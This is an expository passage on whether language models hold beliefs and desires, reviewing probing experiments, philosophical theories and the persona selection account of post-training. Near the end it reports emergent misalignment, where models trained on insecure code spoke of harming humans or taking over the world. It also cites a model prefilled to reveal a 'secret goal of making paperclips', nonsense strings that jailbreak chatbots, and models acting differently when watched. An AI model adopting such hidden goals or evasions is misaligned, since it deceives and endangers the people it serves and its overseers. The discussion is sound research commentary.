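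The pattern that a probe reads may also be the wrong one to edit. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared patterns for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding constant how much each edit disturbed predictions on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the pattern that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed it. A probe can use any pattern that correlates with a concept, including one that has no effect on the model's output. So if an edit based on a probe fails, the model may still be using the information in some other form.

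### How models track what a character believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When the question is what Carla believes a container holds, the correct answer is "coffee" for her own and "unknown" for Bob's.

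The researchers propose that the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. It stores the markers for Carla and her container alongside the word "coffee". When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their markers to find the right drink's marker, then uses that marker to fetch the word "coffee".

This explanation can be tested with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. The researchers copy the model's internal state at the last token of the second story's prompt into its run on the original story. If the copied state already contains the answer, the model should say "tea". If it contains only a marker for the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and say "beer", which is the right answer in neither story. In tests on 80 cases with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying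 the state from a layer between 34 and 52 produced "beer", and copying it from a layer after 56 produced "tea". If the model had merely associated Carla with coffee, it is hard to see why it would answer "beer".

Prakash and colleagues also added sentences stating whether one character could see the other. In a story where the character could not, they replaced the model's representation of that sentence with one from a story where the character could. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The researchers used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so the experiments explain how it succeeds but don't measure how often it does.

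Carla is ignorant in these stories rather than mistaken. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies mistaken beliefs, using texts in which Anna believes that a cup is blue but it is really red. The experiments, mainly on base models from three families with 7 or 14 billion parameters, found two separate components. One stores a colour, and the other selects whether the model reports the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour.

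The storage component does not distinguish belief from reality. An edit designed to change the model's answer about Anna's belief also changed its answer about the real cup, with about 90% of the full effect. To test the selecting component, Steele and colleagues copied it from a text describing someone's belief about a different object, in a different colour. In every test case, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, not the colour in the other text. Removing the component had the opposite effect. In one model, OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing a random component of the same size left its answers intact.

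The interventions on one of the models show that it selects between belief and reality when it processes the question. A researcher with only the probe results might have concluded that this happens earlier, at the colour words, because a probe there distinguished colours that were part of a belief from those that were part of reality with 100% accuracy.

These results come from a small set of templates in which the model only has to name a colour or a material. Steele and colleagues did not test whether the models could predict what Anna would do because of her mistake. Representations of belief may also be less reliable in more varied text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that models' representations of what is true in a story were fairly stable, while their representations of characters' beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt.

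### What a user wants from a reply

There is less evidence about goals. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some wanted appreciation and others criticism. The messages ended with the same sentences, and only an earlier clause revealed which the sender wanted.

Kwon trained a probe to identify a sender's goal from seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on an eighth, so that it could not succeed by memorising words. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe was 100% accurate at its best layer, while a classifier given only the words got 48%, about chance. The probe did equally well in five other models. It also reached 99% in two base models, so post-training did not create the representation. When the sender only implied the goal, by mentioning a birthday present or a professional portfolio, the probe's accuracy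 was between 87% and 95%. The word-only classifier got 65% on these messages, so vocabulary may explain part of that result.

Andreas's example of an intention was a unit that tracked the sentiment of product reviews, but the unit could have represented either the author's intention or just the tone of the text. Kwon tried to separate the two by including warm messages that asked for criticism and neutral ones that asked for appreciation. A probe trained on warm messages identified the goal in neutral ones with 63% to 83% accuracy, which is better than chance but well below the near-perfect results on the simpler messages.

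The models did not always act on the sender's goal. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct offered unrequested feedback to about 35% of the senders who wanted appreciation. Steering it towards appreciation reduced this to 2%. Two of the other five models had a similar problem, and the remaining three responded as the sender wished in 82% to 93% of cases without steering.

This is weaker evidence that the model uses the representation than the removal experiment with Anna's cup. Kwon first steered at the layer where the probe worked best, but this failed and tended to make the unrequested feedback more common. Kwon then searched for a pattern and a layer that worked. At full strength, the steering could also make the model ignore an explicit request for criticism. But even without steering, senders who wanted criticism got feedback 63% to 80% of the time, much more often than those who wanted appreciation, so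 some information about the sender's goal was affecting the replies. Removing the representation that the probe reads and checking whether this difference disappears would test more directly whether the replies depend on that representation.

### When a representation counts as a belief

While these experiments concern a character's beliefs, other researchers look for the model's own, usually by training probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

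Accuracy means the representation is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, because a model's true beliefs should help explain why it performs well. Coherence means related beliefs fit together. If a model represents the chance of winning $10 million as 1%, it should represent the chance of not winning as 99%, and rewording the offer should not change either number. Uniformity means one method of reading beliefs works across subjects, from lotteries to geography. Use means the representation guides the output as a belief would. For example, raising the represented chance from 1% to 10% should make the gamble more attractive to a model that prefers more money. We can predict that effect only if we know the model's desires, so we face the familiar problem of inferring beliefs and desires together.

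Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough. For the simple facts that researchers use to train probes, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, so a probe could be accurate by detecting any of these. Coherence doesn't rule them out either, because most Westerners' beliefs are also fairly coherent.

Negation has been a hard test for truth probes. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported probes with high accuracy, but their dataset contained no negated statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

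When probes for truth fail on negated statements, the fault may lie more with the model than with the probe. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. More capable models therefore seem to represent truth more coherently. However, the paper counted any result better than chance as a success, which is a weak standard for calling something a belief.

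Probe results also depend on which layer is probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes classified simple statements as true or false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes gave almost exactly reversed answers in layers 4 to 10 and worked properly only in the middle layers. One possible explanation is that the early layers encode associations, such as the one between Paris and France, but do not yet incorporate the word "not".

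Changes of format cause similar failures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that a truth probe trained on plain text did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama 3.3 70B when the same kind of statement appeared in a chat, although it worked well at layer 56. Retraining the probe may not solve the problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes, from new probes that were both trained and tested on increasingly unfamiliar text, that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a comparison of 16 models, probes with two categories transferred poorly to new data, while probes with more categories did better.

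These failures concern what a model treats as true. A representation of a character's belief is accurate if it matches what the character thinks, which the story determines. The experiments with Carla and Anna provide good evidence of accuracy and use in simple stories. They provide much less evidence of coherence, for example that a model that represents Anna as believing the cup is blue also represents her as believing it is not red.

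### Representing Darwin's beliefs without sharing them

A model that plays a historical character has to represent views now known to be false. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether it also starts to treat them as true. For each of 15 characters, including Darwin, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They compared these with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

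After training on 300 answers in character as Darwin, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Darwin 98% of the time. But Darwin's false beliefs moved up by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. When the researchers had the model assert one of these beliefs and then asked if it was sure, it defended the belief 14% of the time, compared with 0.5% for false statements that Darwin would have rejected. The model therefore distinguished Darwin's mistakes from other mistakes, but mostly continued to represent both as false.

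More intensive training in the character's values and outlook had a larger effect. The false beliefs moved up by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. So the difference between simulating a belief and holding one may be a matter of degree, and training can change where a model falls between the two. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may detect how plausible a statement is, or how well it fits with other statements, instead of what the model believes.

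### Does the evidence have to start from behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to show whether models have beliefs, desires or intentions. One of their reasons is that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. A model trained on the board game Othello gave very different results when researchers probed for "my piece" and "your piece" instead of "black" and "white". Similarly, a probe for truth might be detecting what experts widely believe instead.

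They also argue that a representation could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief. Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for practical purposes. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. What she accepts resembles a belief in that it guides her actions and fits with her other assumptions. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas what people accept depends on what is at stake, so the lawyer would not bet her house on her client's innocence.

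Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with what models do across many conversations, varying the prompts, the instructions, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They point out that nobody would discover flight by studying a feather, but someone who has watched birds fly can work out what feathers contribute. They accept that looking inside models can produce important results, but they don't think it can be the main part of the explanation.

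The best reply is that behaviour is ambiguous too. A model playing Darwin talks like someone who believes in the aether, and a researcher who only read its answers might conclude that the model believes in it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that there is much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but researchers have complete access to the models' internal activity. Internal evidence is most valuable when a model gives a misleading account of how it reached an answer, or behaves differently because it detects that someone is observing it. Friedman and Duede themselves acknowledge that the first happens often and that the second may happen.

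The Darwin experiment shows how probes and behavioural tests can support each other. The model was more likely to defend a statement when challenged if the statement had scored higher on the truth probe, although the correlation was only 0.21. The challenge was a behavioural test of roughly the kind that Friedman and Duede recommend, and without it nobody could have checked what the probe was measuring. Friedman and Duede are right that a probe result alone does not establish that a model believes something. Their argument is less of a problem for claims that a model represents a character's beliefs, because researchers know what Anna believes and can predict how each edit should change the answer.

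### What this means for Andreas's two claims

C1 is the claim that models sometimes represent the beliefs and goals of authors and characters. The evidence for it is now strong for characters' beliefs in simple stories, and some of that evidence comes from base models. The evidence for goals depends heavily on Kwon's study of a single contrast between wanting appreciation and wanting criticism.

C2, the claim that these representations help to cause what a model writes, is also well supported for beliefs, since copying or removing a representation changed the answers as predicted. Steering worked for goals, but some models often failed to act on a goal that a probe could decode perfectly. None of these experiments tests a complete agent model, in which a belief and a desire together lead to an action. For example, if Anna wants a red cup and believes that this one is blue, she will leave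 it on the shelf. A stronger test would edit the model's representations of her belief and her desire separately, and check whether its prediction of her action changes correctly each time.

Representing someone's goal is different from having it. To recognise a fraudulent email, a model may need to represent the sender's desire for the recipient's money, but it does not have to want the money. Kwon's models represented people's wish for appreciation and sometimes offered them criticism anyway. To have a goal, a model would need at least a stable tendency to act in ways that promote it, and Goldstein and Levinstein find that the evidence for such tendencies is still inconclusive.

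## What it takes to have beliefs and desires

Suppose a chatbot turns down a 1% chance of $10 million, takes a sure $30,000 and explains that a 99% chance of getting nothing is too high. If a person gave this answer, we would assume she believed the stated odds and wanted to avoid leaving empty-handed. Whether the same is true of the chatbot depends partly on what beliefs and desires are. Some philosophers ask only how well attributing beliefs and desires to a system explains what it does, while others also require the system to have the right sort of internal state.

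### Judging by behaviour

The first approach is interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed in the 1970s. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply it to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. In their version, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and is easy to use. The hypothesis that apples fall because they want to reach the ground, for example, has little predictive power because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants this.

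One hypothesis is that the chatbot believes the stated odds and values money by its square root. It would then prefer the gamble once the chance of winning passes about 5.5%, so it should refuse at 3% and accept at 10%, however the user words the offer. A rival hypothesis is that it has picked up a habit of recommending the sure thing, so it should refuse at both. If it accepts at 10% and behaves similarly with other prizes, an interpretationist has good reason to attribute the belief and the desire. We could in principle predict the same answers by working through all the model's arithmetic, but Lederman and Mahowald compare this to using atomic physics to predict whether a friend will want coffee.

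Beliefs and desires don't have to explain everything an agent does. People shiver and misspeak, and we explain this by biology without concluding that they have no beliefs. Similarly, if a model makes up the claim that a professor called Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it may still help us predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. But if it gave wildly inconsistent answers to every question, interpretationists would say it had no beliefs.

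Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well this kind of explanation works. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet on it. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. The probability P of a "yes" to any one decision depends on z through

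log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z)),

where α and β are specific to that decision and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the cases, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate for areas and types of instruction that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula.

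By interpretationist standards, this is good evidence that capable models have beliefs about such cases, but much weaker evidence about desires. For 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt gave the payoffs, how bad each error would be, or the probability at which to act, so the model was in effect told what to want. By contrast, nobody tells our chatbot how much more $10 million is worth than $30,000. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

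### The argument from new names

Lederman and Mahowald also give an argument for attributing intentions to models, starting from the names that models invent. They are challenging a view they call bibliotechnism, which is based on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. On this view, a model passes on what people have written but has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own.

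Bibliotechnism can explain why most of a model's text is meaningful. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because of its causal connection to a word that somebody wrote. A model's words have a similar connection to its training text. Because that text consists of sentences that people can understand, the model also combines its words into sentences that people can understand. So if a model writes "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before.

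New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The argument runs as follows:

1. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in this text.
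2. The name did not get this reference from the training text, where nobody uses it for him.
3. No human being's intentions give it this reference.
4. To introduce a name, one must intend to use it for a particular thing.

If all four premises are true, the model had an intention. Premise 4 is a standard theory of names. In support of premise 3, Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups whose intentions might matter: people who rate the model's answers in training, developers, people who write prompts, and readers. Models write apparently meaningful text even when nobody has rated their answers, developers might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and a random process might generate the prompt. Readers can see words in marks the wind made in sand, but those marks mean nothing. They consider the appeal to readers the most promising of the four, and don't claim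 to have refuted it.

Premise 1 is also open to doubt, because much of the description fits other members of the committee who died at the same time, such as Saint-Just. GPT-4 might have given any of several answers if asked who Marion Starlight was, like a chatbot playing twenty questions. If so, it never intended to refer to Robespierre in particular. A second example avoids this problem by having the model draw a picture out of text characters, name its parts and describe them, so that the picture shows what each name stands for.

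Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that new names provide some evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions, and they are somewhat sympathetic to rejecting premise 1. The argument also helps only a little with the gamble, because a model could intend a name to refer to someone without having any attitude to risk.

### Representations and dispositions to act

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor, require more than behaviour. For the chatbot to believe that the chance of winning is 1%, it must have an internal state that represents this and affects its reasoning and choices in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein, whose paper appeared in 2026, consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. Probes and interventions test two of them: that the state carries information about the chance of winning, and that changing it changes the chatbot's answer. The others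 would amount to the following:

- **Reasoning:** the state leads to sensible inferences, such as that the gamble will probably pay nothing.
- **Structure:** relations between its states mirror relations between the things they represent, so the state for 5% falls between those for 1% and 10%.
- **Selection:** the state exists because keeping track of such chances improved the model's predictions in training.

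Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five. They cite a study especially relevant to belief as a matter of probability, in which Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' internal activity came to encode the probability of each hidden state, given the sequence so far. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that a network trained on the board game Othello chooses moves partly with thousands of one-off rules, which looks less like reasoning from a few beliefs and goals.

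Another objection is that beliefs must be able to change in response to evidence, but a model's parameters are fixed once training ends. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from the text they are given. If the user adds that the lottery is rigged, the chatbot can take this into account for the rest of the conversation, even if the information doesn't carry over to the next one.

They find the case for desires weaker, because nearly every theory of desire requires dispositions to act. Acting mostly by producing text doesn't rule out desires in a chatbot, since a person who could act only by writing would still have them. Agents that write software also carry out long plans, dividing a task into steps and revising the plan when a test fails. But users set these agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of the last, and an agent's behaviour depends on several influences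 with no clear hierarchy.

The first two of these problems seem less serious than the third. Employees also get many of their goals from other people, and developers can give an agent a stored memory. But if a chatbot's caution comes from post-training and its respect for expected value comes from textbooks, the wording of an offer may determine which one it acts on, in which case the chatbot would have no settled attitude to the gamble.

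Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different answers. A chatbot that refuses the gamble with a cautious user and accepts it with a bold one may be trying to please both. However, unless we can say in advance what will please each user, this goal is compatible with any answer and doesn't help us predict the chatbot's choices.

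*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a more positive conclusion about language agents, which are systems that store and use representations written in ordinary language. It concludes that a wide range of theories imply that such systems can have beliefs and desires. It notes that psychofunctionalists might disagree, because language agents are so different from people internally.

### Quasi-beliefs and what has them

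A third approach keeps the behavioural test but leaves open whether the states it identifies are real beliefs and desires. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes chatbots as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret it as having that belief based on its behaviour, and the same goes for quasi-desires. Our chatbot therefore quasi-believes that the chance of winning is 1% if the rest of its behaviour fits that interpretation. In the abstract of a talk from May 2026, Chalmers calls chatbots "at least quasi-agents", which allows that they may be more.

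Even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which we can interpret as believing that a flat has a certain layout and wanting to cover it. Congdon objects that the concept applies to such simple systems that we will eventually need to know whether a chatbot's beliefs are real. This is not much of a drawback for predicting behaviour, since the vacuum cleaner's quasi-beliefs help us predict where it will go.

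According to Congdon, Chalmers concludes that if a chatbot has quasi-beliefs, they belong to the virtual entity we talk to. This entity is tied to a thread, which is a series of processing steps that each receive the record of the conversation so far. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the entity to an online shopping cart, which is a single real thing for the shopper although no single machine contains it. Chalmers doesn't think the quasi-beliefs belong to the trained model, because its parameters are only numbers and do nothing until hardware runs them. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, because providers run many conversations on the same machines and can move a conversation between machines. Providers can even switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to.

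On this view, if the chatbot refuses the gamble today and accepts it tomorrow in a new conversation, two quasi-agents made different choices and neither was inconsistent. This is close to Andreas's position that only the agents a model simulates in a given context have beliefs.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs differ from thread to thread. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another. So different threads of one model start with similar beliefs, which can change during a conversation.

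A thread may not be a single agent either. Congdon points out that a user can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs instantly by asking it to play a villain. If our chatbot refuses the gamble and then accepts it while playing a reckless gambler, both choices belong to the same thread. We could attribute them to two personas instead, but then we need to say what a persona is. *Fictionalism about Personas* contrasts three answers and defends the third. Realists hold that the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that the persona is a fictional character that the model generates. On this last view, the gambler's love of risk is like Macbeth's ambition, which helps us understand what he does although no real person has it. It is a separate question whether the Assistant, the persona that post-training shapes, is more stable than other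 characters.

### Objections and replies

A common objection is that the chatbot is only continuing text. On this view, its training to predict the next token fully explains why it refused the gamble, so beliefs and desires are unnecessary. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that the objection succeeds only if the two explanations compete and the next-token explanation is better. They may not compete, since a complete account of someone's neurons does not obviously rule out explaining her action by what she wanted. The next-token explanation is also uninformative, because it would fit just as well if the chatbot had accepted the gamble. An explanation that cites beliefs and desires at least predicts what the chatbot will do if the odds improve.

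Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience. If the chatbot adds that losing would make it feel sick, its training on text by people who describe such feelings is plausibly a full explanation of the remark, with no need for any feeling. Training might also explain the reason it gives for refusing the gamble, since people often write such reasons. But we can test that reason, unlike the reported feeling, by changing the odds and checking whether the choice changes.

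Another objection is that models' attitudes shift with the prompt:

1. If the chatbot has a certain attitude to the gamble, it should show that attitude however the user presents the gamble.
2. It refuses the gamble in one wording and accepts it in another.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the attitude.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that arguments of this form can provide evidence, but point out that a failure may have some other cause. Models have struggled to count the letters in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", though they know it was Noah's ark. Grzankowski and colleagues still grant that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence that an attitude is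 absent.

The reason for the shift therefore matters. The chatbot has good reason to change its answer if the user mentions that she has large debts, but if she merely lists the options in reverse order, a different answer is evidence against a settled attitude. One could still attribute a settled attitude by treating each conversation as a new agent, but such an agent may face only one or two gambles, and almost any one or two choices fit some combination of beliefs and desires.

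A third objection starts from Bender and colleagues' 2021 argument that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the model's training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. If words need such intent to mean anything, the chatbot's statement that it prefers the $30,000 is meaningless, so it can't be evidence of a preference.

Both premises are disputed. The photocopied "Shakespeare" has a meaning although the photocopier intends nothing. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful, and true or false, even if its uses of names have no link to human chains of communication. Grzankowski and colleagues respond to the claim that models lack communicative intentions by citing Andreas's argument that models may learn to represent intentions while learning to predict text. That reply is incomplete because a model could represent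 someone else's intention without having any of its own.

A better reply is that the conclusion would not settle whether the chatbot has preferences. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing French still has beliefs and desires, whether or not the sentences mean anything when she says them. Similarly, if the chatbot consistently avoided risky bets when it controlled a betting account, this would be evidence of a preference even if its words were meaningless.

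Finally, some theories of desire require feeling. On these theories, wanting the $30,000 partly means being disposed to enjoy getting it or to be disappointed at missing it, so a chatbot that feels nothing has no desires. Defenders of chatbot desires usually reject such theories rather than claim that chatbots have feelings. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism requires neither consciousness nor sentience. Grzankowski and colleagues think we can attribute beliefs and desires to models on undemanding accounts, such as Fodor's, while remaining much more cautious about consciousness.

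They claim that a model that met Fodor's conditions would have a real mental state of a leaner kind, which they call an "F-belief". They don't claim that these accounts are complete, or even true, as theories of human belief, or that they have refuted everyone who denies that models have minds. So someone who thinks desire requires feeling can accept most of what they say and still deny that the chatbot wants the money. Both sides should still expect the chatbot to make the same choices, provided that they agree about how it is disposed to act.

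### What failed predictions would show

The choice between interpretationism and representationalism affects what we should conclude when a prediction fails. Suppose we attribute square-root utility to the chatbot, and it then refuses a 10% chance of the $10 million. An interpretationist can reply that the chatbot is more risk-averse than we thought. If it then accepts a 4% chance, that reply fails, because nobody who believes the stated odds and prefers more money to less should accept at 4% and refuse at 10%.

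We could still explain both choices by saying that the chatbot doubted the odds in one case, or that its desires changed in between. But if we have to add a new belief or desire for every surprising answer, the hypothesis no longer predicts the chatbot's behaviour or explains it well. For an interpretationist, the chatbot then has no settled desire about such gambles, though it may still have beliefs about French history. It also has no settled quasi-desire about the gambles by Chalmers's definition, which leaves open what a real desire would require.

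For a representationalist, whether a system has beliefs doesn't depend on how predictable its choices are. A huge table listing a cautious person's answer to every possible offer would be perfectly predictable, but it wouldn't represent risk or money in the required way. A chatbot might represent the chance of winning as 1% and use this in its reasoning, but still give erratic answers because of random sampling or competing tendencies. Those answers would be evidence against a stable desire, but not necessarily against the belief. Incoherent choices therefore bear directly on whether a model has beliefs and desires if interpretationism is true, while a representationalist also needs to know what inside the model produced them.

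## How training turns many simulated agents into one Assistant

Andreas's argument concerns models that only predict text, whose answers reflect a mixture of likely authors. The chatbots that people ask for advice have also gone through post-training, and usually answer in one recognisable manner. To predict a chatbot's choices, we need to know what its measured attitude to risk reflects. It might reflect the attitudes of the people who wrote the training text or of a character that post-training has shaped, or it might be a by-product of training the model to get high scores.

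### The persona selection model

A base model can already work as a crude assistant. Given a transcript in which a user asks questions and an "Assistant" answers them helpfully, it will probably continue with another helpful answer. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training keeps this arrangement and changes what the model predicts the Assistant would say. The theory has four steps:

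1. During pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, the model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
2. These personas supply hypotheses about the Assistant, who could turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative.
3. Each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant. Hypotheses that predicted the response in the example gain weight, and hypotheses that predicted something else lose it.
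4. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves, so the way to predict the chatbot is to ask what the Assistant would do.

Suppose a base model gives a 60% probability to the Assistant being a careful character and 40% to its being a bold one. Given a choice between a 1% chance of $10 million and a sure $30,000, careful characters gamble 10% of the time and bold ones 80%, so the model gives the gamble a 38% probability.

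Developers then train it on three conversations in which the Assistant tells someone with a minor symptom to see a doctor. A careful character would do this 90% of the time and a bold one 30%, so each conversation triples the odds that the Assistant is careful:

(0.6 / 0.4) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 40.5.

The probability that the Assistant is careful is now about 98%, and the probability that it takes the gamble has fallen to about 12%, although none of the training mentioned money. If the theory is right, a chatbot can acquire an attitude to risk that nobody chose or tested for, because it comes with the rest of the character.

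Real training follows this arithmetic only loosely, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict version. In their account, post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant rather than one fixed character, and the text of a conversation narrows that distribution further. For instance, if a prompt contains enough examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests, the model will keep agreeing to them. This fits Chalmers's view that quasi-beliefs belong to the entity in a particular conversation, and the shared distribution explains why those entities resemble one another.

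### What narrow training does to the rest of the character

Evidence for the theory comes from emergent misalignment, in which training changes far more of a model's behavior than intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond to simple programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. According to the persona selection model, this happens because slipping flaws into someone's code is evidence of a malicious or subversive character, and such a character would behave badly elsewhere too.

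If the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad misbehaviour disappears. The model learns to write essentially the same code in both cases, so the code alone cannot explain the difference. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

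A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to misbehave only on request. That would explain why it behaves well when nobody asks for flaws, but not why unrequested flaws lead to talk of world domination. The remedy may also be incomplete. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

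Training on harmless data can produce the same pattern. After training on archaic names for birds, a model answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and wrote that the United States had 38 states. Training on descriptions of a behavior, rather than examples, can also produce that behavior. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training included no examples of this. A model trained on many articles about how cautious AI assistants are might therefore become a more cautious assistant.

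### The Assistant's resemblance to people and to fictional AIs

Chatbots often talk as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. The remarks alone are weak evidence for a persona, since a model could pick up human phrases without representing a character. The Pokémon case is more interesting because panic might affect a person's decisions in the same way.

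Some of the characters that shape the Assistant are not human. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a common example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI, and post-training probably did not encourage it. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better. The Assistant's attitude to risk may therefore come as much from stories about computers that calculate the odds as from text about people who gamble.

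Evidence from inside models strengthens the case. Researchers can break down a model's internal activity into features, each active on a recognisable kind of text. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, one feature controlled emergent misalignment more than any other. The misbehaviour increased when researchers strengthened this feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so the narrow training had apparently used a type of character that the model already represented.

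Lu and colleagues found a pattern, which they call the Assistant Axis, in the activity of several models. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful professionals, and pushing a model toward the other end makes it respond as if it were not an AI assistant. The axis also exists in the corresponding base models, so post-training did not create it. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant's end. A chatbot may therefore choose between gambles differently after an hour discussing a user's divorce than at the start of a conversation, and the standard test would measure only its choices at the start.

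Marks and colleagues caution that this evidence may be skewed towards features that fit the theory, because features a model has kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learned later. Post-training does create some new features, including ones related to refusing requests, but in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

### Mistakes that no character would make

Chatbots also do things that would be odd for any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said the equation was true. Other models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Strings of apparent nonsense can make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, though it is hard to imagine a character who would be persuaded by them.

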